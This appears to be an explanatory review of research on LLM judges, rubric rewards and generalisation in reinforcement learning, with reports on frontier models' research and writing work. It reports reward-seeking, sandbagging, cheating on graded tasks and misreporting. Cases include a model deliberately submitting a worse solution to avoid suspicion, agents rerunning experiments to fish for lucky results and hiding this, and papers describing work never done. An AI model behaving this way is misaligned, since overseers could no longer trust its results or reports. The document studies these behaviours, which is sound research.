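| Test | Qwen3-8B: before | Scores | Lessons | OLMo-3-7B: before | Scores | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
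| WildChat | 78.1 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 34.5 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 43.6 | 45.9 | 50.8 |
| WildBench | 17.6 | 18.4 | 21.8 | 39.0 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 29.1 | 30.5 | 31.0 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 26.2 |
| Creative writing | 73.8 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

Across all runs, including further ones with GPT-4o as judge or coach, training on lessons beat training on scores in 14 of 16 comparisons on the four unfamiliar benchmarks, with one tie and one loss. On the training prompts, Qwen3-8B gained less from lessons than from scores, which suggests that training on scores overfitted more.

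A stronger coach did not improve transfer. Policies scored higher on WildChat with GPT-4o's lessons than with their own, but lower in six of eight comparisons on the unfamiliar benchmarks. GPT-4o also wrote the rubrics and graded every test, so some of the gains may reflect its preferences. Ye and colleagues report that they saw the same trends with a stronger grader.

It is less clear that the lessons themselves explain the improvement. In a test with a smaller policy, training on scores raised the WildChat result from 64.8 to 67.7, and training on lessons raised it to 68.6. With a teacher that saw only the rubric, and no comments on the policy's answer, the result was 68.1. Imitating a teacher may also transfer better because it keeps the policy close to the starting model, while reinforcement learning pushes it towards whatever scores highest. The content of the feedback does seem to matter,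 though, because the result was 66.3 when the coach could only choose one of ten fixed pieces of advice.

The coach stays fixed in all these runs, but Ye and colleagues also tested a teacher that changes. After each pass through the data, the latest policy became the new teacher. Qwen3-8B's score on the familiar WildChat test rose from 80.0 to 80.7, but its accuracy on IFEval, which tests instruction following outside the training data, fell from 83.1% to 74.9%. A developer who tracked only WildChat would have missed this drop. Mixing in general prompts with the original teacher raised IFEval accuracy to 79.9%.

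*Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) shows that the content of the lessons depends on what they are rewarded for. In a simple game about crossing a frozen lake, lessons rewarded for helping on the same map gave the positions of the obstacles and a route past them, while those rewarded for helping on other maps described the rules and a general strategy.

### Whether writer and judge drift together

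If a judge and a policy learn from each other, both may move away from what people want while agreeing with each other more and more. For example, suppose readers and the judge both prefer 300-word answers, and the policy learns to write 10% more than the judge's standard. If the judge then adopts the policy's typical length as its new standard, ten rounds of this would raise the standard to 778 words, and the policy's scores would not reveal the change.

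Outside information can stop this even if it doesn't remove the bias. If half of the judge's standard always comes from the original human examples, the standard settles at 333 words and the policy at 367, however many rounds follow. All the main systems in this section have some such source:

| System | What adapts | Outside information | Length of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | Rubrics | Human-written rubrics, o3-mini | Three passes through the data |
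| Shao, Asai and colleagues | Rubrics | Web documents, GPT-4.1 | One training run |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | Rubrics, before training | Other models that confirm flaws | Up to eight rounds, with early gains |
| Wu and colleagues | Critic | Wikipedia, program tests | About 15 rounds for biographies |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Judge, before training | Labels from gpt-oss-120b | One round |
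| Shao, Luo and colleagues | Judge and its training labels | Expert grades | Several rounds, the last two without new grades |
| Ye and colleagues | Lessons, sometimes the teacher | Rubrics from GPT-4o | Three passes through the data |

The longest run of improvement in the table had an exact or nearly exact check throughout. In Wu and colleagues' biography runs, accuracy dipped slightly while the critic was learning, then rose until the end. When they replaced the outside checks with random verdicts, the share of correct facts ended at 60.7%, just below the untrained model's 61.9%. Training a critic and a policy together is therefore not enough by itself to improve accuracy. Random verdicts are an extreme test, though, because a judge with no outside check will usually still be right more often than chance.

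Models that judge their own answers come closest to a closed loop. In 2024, researchers at Meta had Llama 2 70B score its own answers and trained it on the resulting preferences. Both its answers and its judging improved over three rounds, the first of which used human-written examples. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) compared its own open-ended answers against rubrics, but its judging was still trained on tasks with exact checks. SERL, a 2025 method, uses no outside signal. The model compares its own answers and is rewarded for judging consistently. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose, but a judge can consistently prefer the wrong answers.

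*Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that a model scoring itself on separate criteria is still vulnerable to reward hacking and may collapse on open-ended tasks. Other work also suggests limits. Sun and colleagues' equations predict a plateau, and in Song and colleagues' experiments self-selection almost stopped helping within two or three rounds. A loop that succeeds for three rounds could therefore still stall soon afterwards.

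It is hard to tell from the published scores whether drift has already occurred. Mathematicians graded DeepSeekMath-V2's contest proofs, and the facts in the biographies were checked against Wikipedia, so an outside standard supports those gains. On chat and creative writing, the graders were mostly language models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They could detect drift towards preferences specific to the policy and its judge, but not drift towards preferences that language models share.

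## What frontier models show

Frontier models, the most capable models of the leading AI companies, have had far more training than the policies in most published experiments. Observing them shows what models can do after training at that scale, but seldom which part of the training is responsible. The companies combine exact checks, human preferences and LLM judges, and they rarely publish the proportions. If a frontier model writes a poor research plan, the cause may be a flawed judge, but the model may also have practised writing too few plans or read too few good ones. Comparing earlier and later versions from a single training run is more informative, because fewer other things change between them.

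### What developers have disclosed

Several companies have disclosed that language models supply part of the reward in training. For Qwen3 (2025), Alibaba used an older Qwen model to compare some answers with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences when there was no reference. For DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), DeepSeek used exact checks on reasoning tasks. On general requests, it used a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt. xAI announced in 2025 that it had used reasoning models as reward models for the style, personality and helpfulness of Grok 4.1. Kimi K2 judged its own open-ended answers. Outsiders cannot compare any of these released models with a version trained without the judge.

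According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, OpenAI researchers added a small share of realistic conversations to a model's usual reinforcement learning. The conversations tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and humility about what the model knows. Responses can't be scored for these traits against an answer key, so the reward presumably came from a model's judgment.

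The model improved on 44 of 53 tests of honesty, deception, flattery, reward hacking and health advice. Training on health conversations alone improved results on tests unrelated to health, and training without health or science data still improved the health results. The trained model was also harder to corrupt with hostile prompts or harmful fine-tuning. This is evidence for claim 2, that a policy improves on kinds of task its training never covered, although a way of behaving carried over rather than a skill such as planning research.

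Companies also publish system cards, safety reports on new models, which contain more about how models react to graders than about the graders themselves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two examples from Anthropic's system cards. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious.

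### What carries over besides skill

A model trained on many graded tasks may learn to do the tasks well, or it may learn to work out what the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

To separate them, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If both sided with the grader, they could not have been ignoring it.

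They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

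The later version's behaviour depended much more than the early version's on what it thought would score well. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it even kept its promise more often than the early version did.

A broader test used harmless preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the results changed little during training. The trend therefore does not seem to come only from later versions absorbing the documents better.

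The released o3 also had safety training, so these percentages do not describe it. The grader in the documents was for verifiable rewards, and the experiment did not compare exact checks with LLM judges. Reward-seeking could be more harmful with an LLM judge, because there are usually more ways to score well without doing the task, but that is an inference.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 updates. If they all go to one kind of task, all 10,000 can reinforce a trick specific to that task. If the developer divides them equally among 100 kinds of task, only 100 can reinforce each specific trick, but all 10,000 can still reinforce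 a habit that helps everywhere.

Careful reasoning and working out what the grader wants are both habits of this kind. Varied training should therefore make transfer to new tasks more likely, as those who hope for broad generalisation expect, but part of what transfers may be skill at pleasing graders. Adding more kinds of task doesn't remove that skill. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model that predicts its grader correctly earns a high reward on the new tasks too, so training doesn't penalise it.

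On a new task with an accurate judge, a reward-seeker does good work. With a flawed judge, it aims for what looks good, and with no judge, it has no incentive to do what its developers wanted. This complicates claim 2, because most tests of transfer use a grader. A model that can guess what graders like will score better on these tests even if its work is no more useful. Similarly, the deception that Liu and colleagues' policy learned carried over to a new benchmark and a new judge. OpenAI's results on honesty and fairness may have the same explanation, although it less easily explains the model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

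An experiment at Anthropic suggests that habits a model learns from graders can stay confined to graded tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of them faulty or impossible to complete honestly. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on many other graded tasks. When an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, it refused, as the normal model would. But it could be led to help with such requests when the prompt said that a grader would score the result and the grader was clearly visible. A graded test may therefore make a model look better or worse than it is in everyday use.

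### Learning a hidden judge's preferences

Reward-seeking requires a model to work out what a judge rewards, and current models can do this from a modest number of scores. Girit, Shor and colleagues at Fulcrum Research, a company that studies AI agents, tested this in *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (2026). An agent wrote instructions for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which used them to write poems. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the poems against a rubric that the agent never saw. The agent could revise its instructions until it had used up a fixed number of scores.

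The final instructions were then tested on new topics, and the result was put on a common scale:

normalised score = (agent's average − average with no guidance) / (average with the rubric visible − average with no guidance)

If poems average 3 with no guidance and 7 with instructions from a model that can see the rubric, an agent whose poems average 6 scores 0.75.

In one run with Claude Fable 5, the rubric was based on the style of John Milton. A general request for skilled poetry scored 3.3 and modern free verse 3.0, but a high Romantic style scored 4.1. The agent built on the Romantic style, adding features one at a time and removing some to check that they mattered. Its final instructions scored 6.19 on new topics, which closed 91% of the gap, and it used 478 of its 1,000 scores. A typical reinforcement learning run uses many thousands of scores, but it changes the policy's weights,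 while Fable 5 changed only a prompt.

Across five rubrics with three runs each, agents generally did better when they were allowed more scores. Fable 5 led at the smaller budgets but did not improve further at the largest, where it performed about as well as Opus 4.6.

A weak judge would not explain this plateau, because the rubric defined success and the judge could still recognise a better match. The agents tended to leave part of their budget unused, and Haiku may not have been able to write the poems that the best instructions called for. The experiment shows that a model can quickly discover a judge's preferences, but not whether the poems were good. Discovering preferences quickly helps if they are sound, but speeds up reward hacking if they are not.

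### Research tasks at Epoch AI and elsewhere

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work, including research planning, data analysis and graphic design. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. The work was graded by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

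On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in a judge used for training. On the TASTE benchmark, most models were close to chance at predicting which research proposals experts prefer.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria in an earlier round. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained 17 points within weeks and OpenAI's gained none. The October round left out one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, so its average slightly understates what the models could do.

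In that round, models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming, than on tasks that needed judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which 22% of runs returned no answer because it had set their length limit too low. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also in October. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for its method's slower training and excluded improvements outside the rules, and the remaining gain seemed to come from methods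 Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both reran almost identical experiments until they got a better result by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. This looks like reward-seeking, although Owen and Bye could not tell how deliberate it was. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still did not match its results, so models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

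*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports similar weaknesses in another test of research. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues gave agents six days to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the agents' results, though they knew that AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. The agents' automatic reviews of their own drafts had raised many of the same objections, but the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. In these cases, recognising the faults was apparently easier than repairing them, so a better judge would not have been enough.

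In a Carnegie Mellon University study reported by Inc. Russia, nine models worked on 15 open scientific problems. None of the 135 papers they wrote met all the requirements, and 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, most often because they described work the model had not done. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and also wrote 11 of the 21 that passed the integrity check. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the ranking of models is less reliable than the finding that most papers had serious faults.

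Models are nevertheless getting better at open-ended work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on a benchmark of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Because people judged the work, the gain can't come from fitting an LLM grader's preferences, but it could have come from any part of the models' training.

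### Why mathematics has moved faster

These results contrast with those in mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The same newsletter calls AI remarkably bad at writing.

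The reward is an obvious explanation, but an exact score is evidently not enough for models to succeed. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a policy can't gain reward by making a faulty proof more persuasive, as it could with an LLM judge. Owen and Bye's task also had an exact score, since the new method either beat the old one or did not, and the models still failed.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task must also be easy to repeat. A thousand agents can attempt the same programming problem in identical copies of the software, but they can't all practise buying something on the same live website. Patel uses this to explain why models have been slow to learn to use computers, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. He also mentions other possible causes, including a shortage of good visual data.

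Research on AI itself partly fits this explanation. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Fable set a record and introduced new ideas, while two earlier models mostly adjusted existing settings. Each run makes only about ten passes through a small set of images, so an agent can try many ideas. The test's organisers also ran each solution 200 times to average out luck. In Owen and Bye's task, each experiment took far more resources, and the models exploited luck instead.

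Checking a theory in the natural sciences can take a very long time. In 1543, Copernicus published his theory that the Earth orbits the Sun. Patel notes in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* that astronomers did not measure the resulting shift in the positions of stars until 1838. Scientists had accepted the theory long before then, using judgment that nobody has managed to write down as a reward.

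An exact checker also helps after training, because an agent can test each step and discard what fails. Success is also measured differently, since one valid proof settles a conjecture no matter how many attempts failed, while Epoch AI averages its scores over all the models' submissions. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts could therefore be valuable in mathematics but useless for an employee's work.

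Writing helps to separate some of these explanations. A model can write thousands of stories as easily as it can attempt thousands of programming problems, and it has been trained on many good ones, so slow practice and a shortage of examples don't easily explain why its prose remains poor. The lack of a reliable judge is a better explanation for writing than for research, where experiments are slow and expensive as well as hard to assess. Developers may also have put less effort into fiction than into mathematics and code, and their published accounts don't rule this out.
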